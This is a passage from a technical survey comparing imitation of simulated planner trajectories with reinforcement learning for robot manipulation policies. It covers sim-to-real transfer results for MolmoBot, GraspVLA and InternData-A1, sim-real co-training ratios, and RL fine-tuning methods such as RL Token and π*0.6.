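The first comparison, from 2023, changed the network as well as the training method. SPOC was a transformer, while the RL policies had a recurrent memory and an older way of combining the images with the instruction. Ehsani and colleagues tried each of these older parts in SPOC, still trained by imitation. The recurrent memory lowered the average success rate from 49.9% to 43.6%, and the older way of combining inputs lowered it to 45.1%. If the two effects add up, the architecture accounts for about 11 of the 19 points between SPOC and RL. The remaining 8 could come from the training method or from too little RL training.

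PoliFormer and SPOC are much closer in architecture. PoliFormer's different image encoder, DINOv2, is unlikely to explain its lead, because the same kind of encoder lowered SPOC's success at finding objects from 55.0% to 47.5%. The main confound here is the budget of 3,456 GPU-hours. More computation for imitation would probably not have closed the gap by itself, since Zeng and colleagues found little benefit from making SPOC deeper or giving it more trajectories of the same kind. Better memory and added text, as in P3Nav, might have closed more of it.

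The number of tasks affects training compute more than it affects the scores. One SPOC network learned all four tasks about as well as four separate networks did, using about 480 GPU-hours at the reported training speed. Each PoliFormer policy learned a single task. If every task needed as much training as object finding, four policies would take nearly 14,000 GPU-hours, and two of them would still fail.

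Copying planners was the better choice on this benchmark when training was limited to a few hundred GPU-hours. RL was better for finding objects, where researchers had a tested reward and could run hundreds of millions of practice steps. No paper in this series trained both methods with the same network and the same large amount of training on all four tasks, so it remains uncertain how large RL's advantage is on object finding and how large its disadvantage is on Fetch.

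## From simulated trajectories to real robots

All the CHORES scores come from a simulator, but SPOC was also tested in a real apartment, where it completed about half of its trials, not counting grasping. An arm that copies simulated grasps must handle real friction and contact as well as real images. According to *MolmoB0T*, the prevailing view has been that this requires at least some real-world data.

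### What changes outside the simulator

A rendered kitchen usually has cleaner surfaces and simpler shadows than a real one, and a network trained only on rendered images can learn to depend on such details. Simulated physics also differs from real physics, which the RAI Institute, a robotics research organisation, attributes to simplified object models and imperfect models of contact. For example, a simulated mug may have the same friction over its whole surface, while a real one may be wet on one side.

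Timing is a less obvious difference. A simulator can pause while the network computes, but time keeps passing for a physical robot, and its motors take a moment to follow each command. MolmoBot, the main VLA trained on MolmoBot-Engine's trajectories, predicts 16 movements and executes 8 of them before it uses new images. At 15 movements a second, the arm acts on old images for about half a second.

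Engineers can reduce the physical differences by measuring the robot and adjusting the simulator until the simulated arm responds to commands as the real one does. This is called *system identification*. *SimVLA* (Baik and Lee, 2026) matches both the joint angles and the path of the gripper, because its policy commands gripper positions.

Domain randomisation can cover some of the remaining differences, but the RAI Institute warns that the range of values for friction and bounce still has to be reasonable. Randomising friction also probably helps imitation less than it helps RL. An RL policy can learn to grip differently when objects slip, but a planner that chooses grasps from geometry chooses the same grasp for a slippery mug as for a dry one. With such a planner, varying the friction helps mainly by filtering out grasps that fail and adding retries to the recorded data.

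Randomisation is more direct for images. MolmoBot's training cameras can be on any side of the workspace, 20 to 80 cm from its centre and 5 to 60 cm above it. The training program also blurs the images, shifts their colours and sometimes converts them to greyscale.

MolmoBot's vision encoder, the part of the network that turns pixels into features, was trained on web images and stays frozen during robot training. It should therefore produce similar features for a rendered mug and a photographed one. Updating the encoder during robot training might tune its features to quirks of the renderer. Freezing the encoder reduces this risk but doesn't remove it, because the rest of the network can still learn those quirks.

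### MolmoBot on a real arm

MolmoBot tested its policies on a Franka arm in four rooms, one of them at a second institution. Each room had ten pick-and-place tasks, such as putting a banana in a bowl, and each policy attempted every task three times, for 120 trials per policy. A trial lasted at most a minute, and unsafe behaviour such as a fast collision counted as a failure. MolmoBot was trained without any data from a real robot. The policies it was compared with, π0 and π0.5, were trained on more than 10,000 hours of real-world data and then trained further on DROID, which people recorded with the same type of arm.

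| Room | MolmoBot | π0 copy, simulated data only | π0.5 | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Workroom | 90% | 60% | 27% | 3% |
| Kitchen | 70% | 53% | 63% | 20% |
| Bedroom | 87% | 23% | 10% | 0% |
| Office | 70% | 50% | 57% | 13% |
| All 120 trials | 79.2% | 46.7% | 39.2% | 9.2% |

The 40-point gap between MolmoBot and π0.5 is far too large to be due to chance, even given that the 120 trials cover only 40 different tasks.

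To separate the effects of the data and the network, the researchers trained a copy of the π0 architecture on simulated trajectories alone. It succeeded in 56 of 120 trials, or 46.7% (the paper's text gives 46.5%), while π0 itself succeeded in 11. They conclude that the data explain the difference. This is mostly convincing, although the copy's vision encoder stayed frozen and its training data consisted almost entirely of picking and placing, the only skill tested. π0 had learned from a wider range of tasks.

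The network also mattered. A version of MolmoBot that uses only current images scored 72.5% after training on the same simulated data for the same number of steps as the π0 copy. Its newer vision-language model and different action head therefore added about 26 points. The copy succeeded in only nine more trials than π0.5.

Camera position also explains part of MolmoBot's lead. DROID's cameras mostly look over the robot's left or right shoulder, and the researchers identified the kitchen as the room with that kind of view. In that room, MolmoBot beat π0.5 by two trials out of 30, and π0.5 beat the π0 copy by three. In the other three rooms combined, MolmoBot succeeded 82% of the time and π0.5 31%. A policy that works wherever someone puts the camera is useful, and a simulator can easily vary the camera's position. But these results are better evidence for the value of varied camera angles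 than for the quality of simulated grasps.

The researchers also varied the training data in experiments with picking alone. Increasing the number of demonstrations from 10,000 to 50,000 improved results on the real arm. Increasing the number of object classes from 10 to 100 helped in simulation, but the gain on the real arm soon levelled off. Using more houses made little difference, whereas it had added 13.5 points for SPOC. A likely reason is that a robot searching for a mug has to understand the layout of a house, while an arm at a table sees only a small part of one room.

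### Real doors and a second test

The results on doors were much weaker. The MolmoBot researchers trained a specialist policy for a wheeled robot with two arms and tested it three times on each of three real doors, which it had to pull open. It grasped the handle in four of the nine trials and opened the door in two, whereas in simulation it opened 77.7% of doors. Hardware faults affected five of the real trials, including both successes, so the test gives only a rough idea of the policy's performance.

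Both successes were on the same door. The other two doors had their handles on the right, which was uncommon in the training data, and the researchers think this made grasping less reliable. If so, the problem is easy to fix, because the program can generate more doors with handles on the right. The robot also learned to pick up objects and open cabinets, but the paper gives success rates for those skills only in simulation.

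Two months later, *MolmoAct2*, also from Ai2, reported another test on the Franka arm, with randomly placed cameras, unfamiliar objects and five tasks of 15 trials each. MolmoBot averaged 48.4% and π0.5 45.2%, a difference of about two trials. MolmoBot's large lead over π0.5 had disappeared, even though random camera positions should have favoured it. The tasks were different, and some, such as putting a pipette in a tray, may suit simulated training less well. The MolmoAct2 model, which learned to control this arm from a cleaned-up selection of DROID recordings, averaged 87.1%. Ai2 ran both tests, and no outside group has yet settled the matter.

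The two Ai2 models ranked in the opposite order in simulation, where MolmoBot averaged 64.1% and MolmoAct2 20.6% on the tests from the MolmoBot paper. *Zero-HLM* (2026) found a smaller reversal on one humanoid task. A policy trained on 100 real demonstrations succeeded 40% of the time on the robot and 31% in simulation, while one trained on 100 simulated demonstrations succeeded 35% of the time on the robot and 39% in simulation. Simulated benchmarks evidently favour policies trained in a simulator, so they are a poor way to compare simulated with real training data.

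Simulation results can also mislead engineers about design choices. MolmoBot can output either the joint positions the arm should reach or the change from its current position. The two did about equally well in simulation, but target positions worked much better on the real arm.

### Grasping as a single skill

The strongest results from simulated actions alone are for one skill, grasping. For *GraspVLA*, Deng, Yan and colleagues (2025) generated a billion frames of a robot arm picking up 10,680 different objects, which took 160 graphics processors ten days. They trained the network on these frames together with ordinary web images with boxes marking the objects.

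GraspVLA first predicts a box around the object it should pick up, then a position for the gripper, and then the movement. Web images contain no robot actions, so they train only the first step. The robot is meant to learn what an object such as a charger looks like from web images, and how to close its gripper around an object from simulation.

Deng and colleagues tested this on a real arm with 30 objects, half from categories missing from the simulated data. They varied the lighting, tablecloth, table height and clutter, and allowed up to three grasp attempts per trial. They also trained π0 on the same simulated grasps, with and without its real-robot pretraining. Each average in the results table covers 150 trials.

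| Policy | Simulated categories | Categories known only from the web |
|---|---|---|
| GraspVLA | 93% | 90% |
| π0 network, no real-robot pretraining | 80% | 37% |
| π0, with real-robot pretraining | 61% | 31% |

Surprisingly, pretraining on real robots made π0 worse. Behaviour learned on other robots may have interfered. GraspVLA's lead on unfamiliar categories suggests that the web images helped, though its network also differs from π0's. The method may not work as well for opening a drawer or pouring, where recognising the object is a smaller part of the problem.

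### Simulated pretraining with examples of each task

In *InternData-A1*, Tian, Yang and colleagues (2025) covered more skills, with 630,000 simulated trajectories (7,433 hours) of four kinds of robot doing 70 tasks, including some with cloth and liquids. They pretrained a π0 network on this dataset and compared it with the official π0, whose real-world training data are private. Before the comparison, both networks were trained further on examples of each test task.

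Across 49 simulated tasks, the network pretrained on simulated data succeeded 60.0% of the time, the official π0 55.0%, and a network with no robot pretraining 23.5%. On five everyday tasks with real robots, the network pretrained on simulated data was about 6 points ahead of the official π0. On four harder ones, including folding clothes and unscrewing bottle caps, the two did about equally well.

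These results show that simulated trajectories can replace real ones in pretraining, but not whether a robot still needs real examples of the task it will perform. To test this, Tian and colleagues gave the pretrained network only simulated examples of ten selected tasks. On real robots, it succeeded more than half the time on average. For the six tasks that used 500 simulated examples each, success rates ranged from 50% for making a sandwich to 87% for closing a microwave.

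For four of the ten tasks, they also measured how many simulated examples it took to match 200 real ones. Sorting rubbish and wiping a stain took about 200. Flipping a package and picking up an object from a spoken-style description took around 1,600, or about eight simulated examples for each real one. Each policy had only 30 trials, so these counts are approximate. A simulated episode costs less than 0.3 cents to generate, so eight cost less than 2.4 cents. As with MolmoBot-Engine, this price excludes the engineers' work, and the method also required the simulated cameras and joint controls to match the real robot closely.

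Simulated datasets vary widely in how well they transfer to real robots. Tian and colleagues pretrained another π0 network on RoboCasa, an earlier simulated dataset. It reached 50% on the easier simulated tests, 10 points below the network pretrained on their own dataset, but it averaged 18% on two real tasks where theirs averaged 75%. They attribute the difference to their dataset's more realistic images and larger size. Variety of movement seems to matter too. Leaving out pick-and-place tasks, 31% of the data, lowered success in simulation by only 1 point, while leaving out the longer tasks, 22% of the data, lowered it by 4. MolmoBot's dataset heavily emphasizes picking and placing, so it may be a poor basis for other skills.

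Other attempts to use simulated data alone have done worse. In *AffordSim* (2026), π0.5 trained on simulated demonstrations averaged 25% success over four real tasks, ranging from 40% for putting a banana on a plate to 10% for hanging a mug on a rack. *Efficient Sim-to-Real Transfer of World-Action Models from Synthetic Priors* (2026) reports an average success rate of 35% after training on about 800 simulated demonstrations per task, which was better than a simpler type of policy trained on 10 or 50 real demonstrations.

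### How much real data to mix in

Many groups train on both kinds of data at once, which they call *co-training*. *HyperSim* (2026) gives the usual loss as

$$L=\alpha L_{\text{sim}}+(1-\alpha)L_{\text{real}},$$

where α is the probability of drawing a training example from the simulated data. With α at 1, the policy learns from simulation alone.

The ratio need not match the relative sizes of the two datasets. If a group has 100 real and 1,500 simulated trajectories of equal length, pooling them makes α about 0.94. With α set to 0.5, the policy trains on each real trajectory 15 times as often as each simulated one.

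With these numbers of trajectories, *Getting Out and Getting Back* (2026) reports a rise from 52% with real data alone to 86% with real and simulated data combined. The improvement was largest in conditions that the real recordings did not cover. Grounding the simulated world in the real one added 18 points on average, and grounding the simulated behaviour added 10.

Studies disagree about the best ratio. For picking up and placing a cup, *Sim-and-Real Co-Training* (2025) found that 99% simulated data worked best and that an even mixture was worse. With more than 99% simulated data, the success rate fell from 95% to as low as 60%. At 99.9%, only one example in a thousand is real, so the network can probably fit the simulated images while barely fitting the real ones.

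An optimum of 99% simulated data can be close to what simple pooling produces, because simulated datasets are usually much larger than real ones. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Sim-and-Real Co-Training in Generative Robot Policies* (2026) describes a set-up with about 3,000 simulated trajectories in which pooling alone makes 98.4% of the examples simulated.

In *Where Success Breaks* (2026), by contrast, the best mixture for π0.5 was close to even. On unfamiliar cases of one task, a policy that started from mixed data reached 70.0%, one that started from simulated data 60.0%, and one that started from 50 real demonstrations 46.7%. All three were then trained further on data that included real demonstrations, so the 60.0% result does not reflect simulation alone. The right ratio seems to depend on the size of each dataset and on how closely the simulation resembles the robot's surroundings, so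 each group has to tune it.

When simulated and real demonstrations are mixed, differences in the images may be a bigger problem than differences in the movements. *Zero-HLM* kept the actions from 25 simulated demonstrations but replaced the simulated images with real ones. It concluded that the simulated actions transferred well and that the mismatch between simulated and real images was an important obstacle.

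### A pantry and a home

SimVLA, from October 2026, goes further than MolmoBot in testing mobile robots. Baik and Lee used scripted skills and a motion planner to generate about 200,000 trajectories (2,778 hours) of 35 kitchen tasks. The simulator also produced about a million questions and answers about the scenes, such as where an object is, to teach the network spatial relations. After this first stage of training, they ran the policy in other simulated homes and added 22,000 of the resulting trajectories to its training data. These trajectories include missed grasps and awkward positions, which the planner's recordings lack.

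In a mock kitchen, SimVLA scored 54.4%, which was better than π0.5 trained on 50 real demonstrations per task from that kitchen but worse than π0.5 trained on 200, which scored 67.8%. The score is the average share of a task's subgoals that the robot completed, so a robot that finds and grasps a mug but drops it gets partial credit.

When the robot moved elsewhere, the policy trained on 200 demonstrations dropped to 21.3% in a pantry and 29% in a real home, while SimVLA did about as well as before. The home test had only two tasks with ten trials each, and demonstrations from several kitchens would have made a stronger baseline than 200 from one. Even so, the result supports generating varied scenes in simulation.

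Baik and Lee's planner also demonstrates how to search for an object that is out of view, which addresses part of the imitation gap. In a simulated test with hidden objects, SimVLA often found and picked them up, whereas MolmoBot never succeeded. MolmoBot's planner did not need to search, so the failure reflects its demonstrations more than simulated data in general.

### The argument for real-world data

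Physical Intelligence, which makes the models π0 and π0.5, and Generalist, which makes GEN-0 and GEN-1, rely on large collections of real-world data. A recording of a real towel contains the right physics, so the companies don't have to work out how to simulate it.

Zhu and colleagues also cite GEN-0 and GEN-1 as evidence that robot models improve predictably with more computation and more data from physical interaction. A company that can predict the gain from another 10,000 hours of recordings can decide whether they are worth the price. But this predictability does not show that simulated hours would be worth less. To show that, someone would have to train the same network on increasing amounts of each kind of data and test both versions on the same real tasks, at equal cost. MolmoBot's picking results also improved with more demonstrations, though over a much smaller range.

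Real data may also become easier to collect. The RAI Institute describes hand-held copies of a robot's gripper, which people use to do tasks directly. This is faster than steering a robot, lets the person feel the forces, and works in ordinary homes. The recordings lack some measurements that a simulator provides automatically, such as the robot's joint angles.

Some researchers who favour simulation have moved towards combining simulated data with other data. The group that made InternData-A1 drew 64% of the training examples for a later model, *InternVLA-A1* (2026), from that dataset and the rest from other sources, including real robots and videos of people. The MolmoBot researchers expect that a robot may need data from the place where it will work, including its failures there, to be reliable. They want simulation to supply the easy interactions so that people can spend their time recording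 the difficult ones.

### Tasks still without a test

The policies that succeeded on real robots after training only on generated data handled rigid objects and objects with hinges, such as boxes and microwaves. MolmoBot and SimVLA leave out cloth. InternData-A1 includes it, but the clothes-folding policy trained on examples of the real task, and none of the ten tasks in the simulation-only test required folding. Tian and colleagues consider tying shoelaces and threading a needle too difficult to simulate for now. Pouring has had a limited trial in *AffordSim*, where π0.5 succeeded in three of ten attempts.

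Shirt folding would be a good next test, because InternData-A1 contains simulated examples of it. A group could train a policy on those examples alone and then have it fold a real shirt.

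## Imitation first, then reinforcement learning on task success

MolmoBot learned only from a planner's trajectories, and in its main test on a real arm it failed about a fifth of its pick-and-place trials. Engineers could generate more trajectories, or they could let the robot practise and reward it when it succeeds. FLaRe did the latter in simulation and raised success on Fetch from 14% to 67% with a sparse reward. VLA researchers now often train in the same order, using imitation to get a policy that sometimes succeeds and then RL to make it succeed more often.

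### What a 20% success rate changes

A policy that succeeds once in 1,000 attempts seldom learns anything from a sparse reward, because most batches contain no success. At a 20% success rate, a batch of 32 attempts contains six or seven successes on average, and fewer than one batch in 1,000 has none.

Failures also become useful once there are successes to compare them with. If the success rate is *p*, the chance that two attempts have different outcomes is 2*p*(1 − *p*). This is 0.2% for the first policy and 32% for the second, so the same amount of practice gives the second 160 times as many informative comparisons. This chance is highest at a success rate of 50% and is below 10% at 95%, which is one reason the last few failures are slow to remove.

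After imitation training, the policy already completes the task some of the time, so the engineer can often leave out the reward terms for partial progress, along with their weights, and write only a test of whether the task is done.

*EXPO-FT* (2026) gives a rule of thumb for when to start RL. If a VLA cannot already do a task reasonably well, it first imitates human demonstrations until it succeeds about 40% of the time. Imitation does not always get that far. In *Learning from Hindsight for VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026), π0.5 imitated 20 demonstrations for each of nine tasks and still never put a green container in a bowl. An RL batch of 32 attempts of up to 30 seconds each would take about 16 minutes of robot time, and at first every attempt would fail.

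RL may mostly make existing abilities reliable. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Ways to Succeed*, used PPO on two VLAs that had already learned a set of simulated tasks by imitation. Success rose from 41% to 75% for π0 and from 52% to 77% for π0.5. They then ran π0's imitation policy and its final policy up to 256 times each from 32 starting situations. The final policy needed far fewer attempts to succeed, but the gap between the two policies narrowed as the number of attempts grew. Evidently the imitation policy could already succeed in many of these situations, but only rarely did.

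Successful attempts also became more varied during RL, even though attempts as a whole became more alike. Li and colleagues encouraged this variety with a bonus for successes that differ from other attempts at the same task. On a physical two-armed robot, the bonus raised success in unfamiliar conditions from 64.1% to 73.3%. They present the bonus as potential-based shaping, which would leave the best policy unchanged, but the usual guarantee does not apply because the potential is not zero at the end of a successful episode. A policy could in principle earn more reward by choosing an unusual method over a more reliable one.

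### Planner trajectories against PPO in one VLA

Liu and colleagues made the most direct comparison of the two training methods on a large VLA. They trained OpenVLA to put an object on a plate with a simulated arm, either by copying a motion planner or by PPO with a sparse reward. Each training episode used one of 16 objects and one of 16 table surfaces, with the object and plate in random positions.

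The planner's recordings contained many steps in which the arm barely moved, and policies that copied them often got stuck. Liu and colleagues removed these steps, about a third of the total, before training, which largely solved the problem.

They then trained imitation policies on up to 64,000 trajectories, but success levelled off at about 16,000, both on familiar scenes and on unseen objects and tables. On the unseen ones, PPO overtook the best imitation policy after about 400,000 steps of practice. That is similar to the amount of experience in 16,000 of the planner's trajectories, which average about 20 steps each, or some 320,000 in total. By the end of training, PPO's success rate on unseen objects and tables was 42.6% higher in relative terms.

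Liu and colleagues also tested 15 specific changes. The table averages the results by type of change, and the last two columns show what fraction of its success in familiar scenes each policy lost.

| Test conditions | Imitation | PPO | Lost by imitation | Lost by PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar scenes | 78.1% | 93.8% | | |
| Changed appearance (5 tests) | 64.2% | 76.6% | 18% | 18% |
| Changed objects, receptacles or wording (7 tests) | 54.0% | 72.8% | 31% | 22% |
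| Changed positions or moving objects (3 tests) | 39.8% | 78.3% | 49% | 17% |

PPO scored 16 points higher on familiar scenes and 12 points higher under changed appearance, although the paper's text calls the two methods comparable in both cases. Both methods lost the same proportion of their performance when appearance changed, so RL gave no extra protection against such changes. Practice on 16 tables probably teaches a policy little more about new tables than demonstrations on the same 16 do.

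PPO's advantage was largest when something was out of place. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, the PPO policy succeeded 80% of the time and the imitation policy 34%. When the object jumped to a new position during the attempt, they succeeded 75% and 29% of the time. The imitation policy tended to keep moving towards the wrong place, whereas the PPO policy had trained on its own mistakes and learned to correct them.

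Better demonstrations might have narrowed this gap. Liu and colleagues don't mention adding noise or retries to their planner's recordings, while MolmoBot-Engine uses both to teach recovery. A planner could also start from many different arm poses with little extra effort. PPO may therefore have added more to this fairly plain planner data than it would add to the best data a planner can produce.

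PPO also beat GRPO and DPO, two methods popular for training language models. GRPO has no critic and instead compares each attempt's reward with the average for a group of attempts. DPO uses stored pairs of attempts and makes the better one in each pair more probable relative to the worse one. PPO did better than every version of GRPO that Liu and colleagues tried, including one in which all the attempts in a group started from the same position. They suspect that GRPO's comparisons become unstable because every action changes the situation the robot faces next. They attribute DPO's weaker results to the sparse reward, which makes it hard to tell which of two attempts was better, and to the difference between stored data and live execution. Two runs per method on a single task provide only moderate evidence against GRPO or DPO.

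PPO took 42 hours on a single A100, which is little compute for a model of this size, but the experiments covered only simulated pick-and-place tasks.

### A stronger imitation baseline

Poyarkov, Staroverov and Panov (2026), in *Leveraging Offline Supervision for Efficient and Generalizable Reinforcement Learning*, repeated the comparison and trained a stronger imitation policy than the original, using 2,000 planner trajectories instead of 16,000 and 7,500 training steps instead of 60,000. Their policy succeeded 82% of the time on familiar scenes and 62% on changed ones, compared with 78% and 55% for the original. Some of the original plateau may therefore have come from training for too long.

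PPO was still clearly ahead, with 92% and 77%. Its lead was 36 points for changed positions and 15 for changed objects and wording, but only 2 for changed appearance.

Poyarkov and colleagues then looked for the best way to combine the two methods. They started every run from a version of OpenVLA trained on a small number of demonstrations.

| Training | Steps of practice | Familiar scenes | Changed scenes |
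|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1 million | 75% | 64% |
| PPO, starting from the imitation policy | 1 million | 87% | 69% |
| PPO, with a penalty for departing from the imitation policy | 1 million | 93% | 77% |
| PPO | 2 million | 92% | 77% |

The penalty halved the practice the policy needed. It stayed at full strength for the first 100,000 steps and then faded to zero by step 300,000, so the policy could imitate at first and improve freely later.

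The imitation policy was more useful as a temporary guide than as a starting point. The run that started from it reached only 51% on changed positions, compared with 67% for ordinary PPO after the same amount of practice. Poyarkov and colleagues suggest that the weights had settled so firmly on the planner's behaviour that RL had trouble changing them. They trained most versions only twice, but the result is a reason not to do as much imitation as possible before RL.

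### A person who judges each attempt

A simulator can check whether an object is on a plate, but a physical robot needs another source for the success signal. The simplest is a person who watches each attempt and records whether it succeeded. *RL Token* uses this signal to improve π0.6, a successor to π0.5, on four high-precision tasks: driving a small screw, fastening a zip tie, plugging in an Ethernet cable, and plugging in a charger.

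The VLA first learns each task from 1 to 10 hours of teleoperated demonstrations and then stays frozen. A small added network compresses its internal features into one vector, the RL token, by learning to reconstruct the features from it. A small policy receives this vector, the robot's own position readings and the movement the VLA proposes, and learns to output a movement *a* that minimises

$$-Q(x,a)+\beta\lVert a-\tilde a\rVert^2.$$

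*Q* is the critic's estimate of future reward in situation *x*, and *ã* is the VLA's proposal. The second term keeps the small policy close to the VLA, and removing it reduced performance more than any other change the researchers tested. The small policy could minimise that term by copying the VLA, so the training program sometimes omits the proposal from the small policy's input.

Each movement covers 10 steps, or 0.2 seconds. The hard part of a task lasts 5 to 20 seconds, so the robot makes 25 to 100 decisions instead of 250 to 1,000. The critic therefore propagates the final reward back through far fewer decisions to reach the first action. Two earlier methods that chose one step at a time failed to learn the Ethernet task.

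Training took 400 to 1,000 attempts per task, which produced between 15 minutes and 5 hours of robot data. The success rate for driving the screw rose from 20% to 65%, and the robot did the hard part of some tasks up to three times as fast. On the Ethernet task, the VLA already succeeded reliably, so training mainly made it faster. Half of its insertion attempts were quicker than every human demonstration. It had learned, without being shown, to press the connector against the port and wiggle it.

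An imitation policy would not have discovered this. When the researchers used DAgger to copy the human corrections from the same training, the robot succeeded about as often on the Ethernet task but was much slower.

The operator also corrects the robot when necessary. These corrections may be consistent in one direction of movement and vary in another, so *BEE* (2026) learns how reliable they are in each direction and gives the policy more freedom where they vary. Across three physical tasks and one simulated task, it averaged 91.2% success, compared with 57.5% for the RL Token method with the same amount of practice.

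### π\*0.6: practice as supervised learning

In *π\*0.6*, Amin, Aniceto and colleagues (2025) also have a person judge each attempt, but they update the VLA itself, which has a backbone of about 4 billion parameters and an action head of 860 million. Physical Intelligence, which built the model, describes the process as demonstrations, coaching with corrections, and then practice.

The reward needs no task-specific design. It is −1 for each step until the task succeeds, and failure adds a large penalty. A separate network, the value function, learns from recorded attempts to predict how many steps remain until success. Its training targets come from the recorded outcomes rather than from its own later estimates (bootstrapping), so errors in those estimates cannot feed back into its training.

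Suppose the value function predicts that folding a shirt will take another 300 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts another 210. The robot has made 90 steps' worth of progress in 50 steps, so its movement has an advantage of +40. If the advantage exceeds the task's threshold, the training program adds "Advantage: positive" to the VLA's input for that movement. Otherwise, it adds "Advantage: negative". The VLA learns to predict all the recorded movements, good and bad, from inputs that include this label. At run time, it always receives the positive label, so it produces the kind of movement that tended to go well.

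This is still supervised learning, so it avoids much of the instability of policy-gradient methods. Amin and colleagues report that it significantly outperformed a version of PPO trained on the same robot data. They also restart each round of practice from the pretrained weights, which prevents the policy from drifting over several rounds.

Practice more than doubled successful completions per hour for making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved the failure rate on both. The robot made espresso for 13 hours without stopping and folded unfamiliar laundry in a new home for more than two hours. Both tasks involve materials that are hard to simulate, which is a good reason to practice on physical robots.

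### The model's own estimate of the steps remaining

Seyed Ghasemipour, Wahid and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improving Embodied Foundation Models*, removed the human judge as well. During the imitation stage, their 3-billion-parameter model learns to predict both the demonstrated action and the number of steps left until the goal. A frozen copy then supplies the reward:

$$r_t=d(o_t,g)-d(o_{t+1},g),$$

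where *d* is the expected number of steps from observation *o* to goal *g*. If the estimate falls from 40 to 38, the robot earns 2. An attempt counts as a success when the estimate gets close to zero.

This is a dense reward that nobody wrote by hand. It resembles potential-based shaping, with the estimate as the potential. For stability, Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues train the policy with a simple RL method that has no critic and does not reuse old data.

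On physical robots that push coloured blocks around a table, practice raised success from about 62% to about 87% while adding only 3% to the number of episodes. Starting with four times as many human demonstrations made almost no difference to success, either before or after practice. One person supervised three or four robots for about 20 hours, putting back blocks that fell off the table and shuffling the blocks when necessary.

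The robots then practised pushing a toy banana, which was not in the demonstrations and tends to spin when pushed in the wrong place. After about eight hours of practice with two robots, the success rate rose from 63% to 85%. The model's pretraining on web images and text probably helped it estimate progress with an unfamiliar object. In simulation, reward models without this pretraining worked much worse.

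The method shares the weaknesses of other learned reward models, which are trained on too few failures. Seyed Ghasemipour and colleagues found that the success rate can peak and then fall as practice continues, and they suspect that the policy over-optimises the reward. In a simulated task where the robot had to push a peg fully into a socket, the camera images did not show whether the peg was all the way in, so the researchers added a reward from the simulator's success test.

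### A simulator's check, with real demonstrations alongside

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning-Based Sim-Real Co-Training for VLA Models*, let the robot practise in simulation and used real demonstrations to keep it suited to the real world. For each task, they recorded 20 to 50 demonstrations on a physical arm and used MimicGen to turn them into 1,000 simulated ones. The VLA imitated both sets. It then practised in simulation with the combined loss

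$$L=L_{\text{RL}}+\beta\,L_{\text{SFT}}(D_{\text{real}}),$$

where the second term is ordinary imitation of the real demonstrations. The table gives average success on a physical arm over four tasks: picking and placing, pushing a cube, opening a drawer and closing one.

| VLA | Real demonstrations | Real and simulated demonstrations | With RL in simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 9.1% | 40.0% | 64.0% |
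| π0.5 | 26.7% | 45.9% | 66.1% |

π0.5 improved most at opening a drawer, from 10% to 65%, though with only 20 trials. Even after RL, it pushed the right cube just 18% of the time.

Shi and colleagues still relied on reward engineering. They used a sparse reward only for π0.5's picking and placing, and wrote dense rewards by hand for the other tasks, even though the policies had already learned from demonstrations. The reward for opening a drawer has a possible loophole. It can give about 2.7 per step while the drawer is 85% open, and gives 5 when the drawer is open far enough to count as a success. If the episode ends at that moment, a policy would earn more reward by holding the drawer nearly open for two steps than by finishing. The policies still learned to open the drawer, so the loophole did little harm here.

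The paper also reports how long the work took, which is rare. Building the simulator, which served all four tasks, took about one working day. Recording 200 real demonstrations of drawer opening took about two working days. Generating the simulated demonstrations took 1.5 hours of unattended computation, and RL took another 9.4 hours on two H100 processors. The policy trained with RL and 20 real demonstrations did better than one trained only to imitate 200 real demonstrations. The time spent on simulation and RL therefore looks worthwhile, but the paper doesn't report the time spent writing the rewards or choosing training settings, which differ from task to task.

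### Work left for people

A person can judge an attempt in a second but has to be present for the whole experiment. On the Ethernet task in *RL Token*, five minutes of useful data took about 40 minutes of experiment time. At that rate, five hours of data would take a working week, although less time is probably lost between attempts when each one is longer. The researchers say a person is still needed to give rewards, make corrections and decide when to hand over control, and they suggest automating some of this work.

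Resetting the scene may be harder to automate than judging success. A robot can push blocks back to the middle of a table, but it cannot easily unfold a glued box or put ground coffee back in the grinder. A simulated scene can be reset automatically, which is a large practical advantage of Shi and colleagues' approach.

People also have to keep the robot's practice safe and step in before something breaks. This takes skill, and their corrections are not always good. Amin and colleagues label every correction as positive, but acknowledge that even experts cannot correct a robot consistently and that interrupting it is disruptive. The problem is worse for humanoids because their operators have to control a whole body and two complex hands. *ROVE* (2026) warns that a policy copying such corrections can pick up hesitation and mistakes, and therefore uses RL to identify which parts are worth learning.

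### Imitation as the first stage

Shi and colleagues also tried skipping the imitation stage, starting RL directly from the pretrained π0.5 and using the demonstrations only as an extra loss. On picking and placing, the success rate in simulation stayed near zero for several million steps, and the physical robot never succeeded. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, OpenVLA did learn without a warm-up, though more slowly than with one, but it had already been trained on a large collection of robot demonstrations.

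Imitation could not fully replace the RL stage either, even with better data. Shi and colleagues recorded an RL-trained policy in simulation and trained π0.5 to imitate those recordings together with the real demonstrations. The resulting policy opened the drawer in 20% of trials, compared with 65% for π0.5 trained directly with RL using a similar amount of simulated experience. The gap was much smaller on picking and placing, where imitation succeeded in 75% of trials and RL in 81%.

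These results support using imitation as the first stage of training. They also weaken the argument that RL takes too much labour, because three of the four methods tested mainly on physical robots needed no hand-written measure of progress for each task. Those methods relied on people to judge success or on a model's estimate of the steps remaining.

All four methods used at least some human demonstrations. None of them applied reinforcement learning on a physical robot to a policy trained only on a planner's trajectories. MolmoBot would be a reasonable candidate for this, because even on real doors it succeeded roughly often enough for a sparse reward to be useful.
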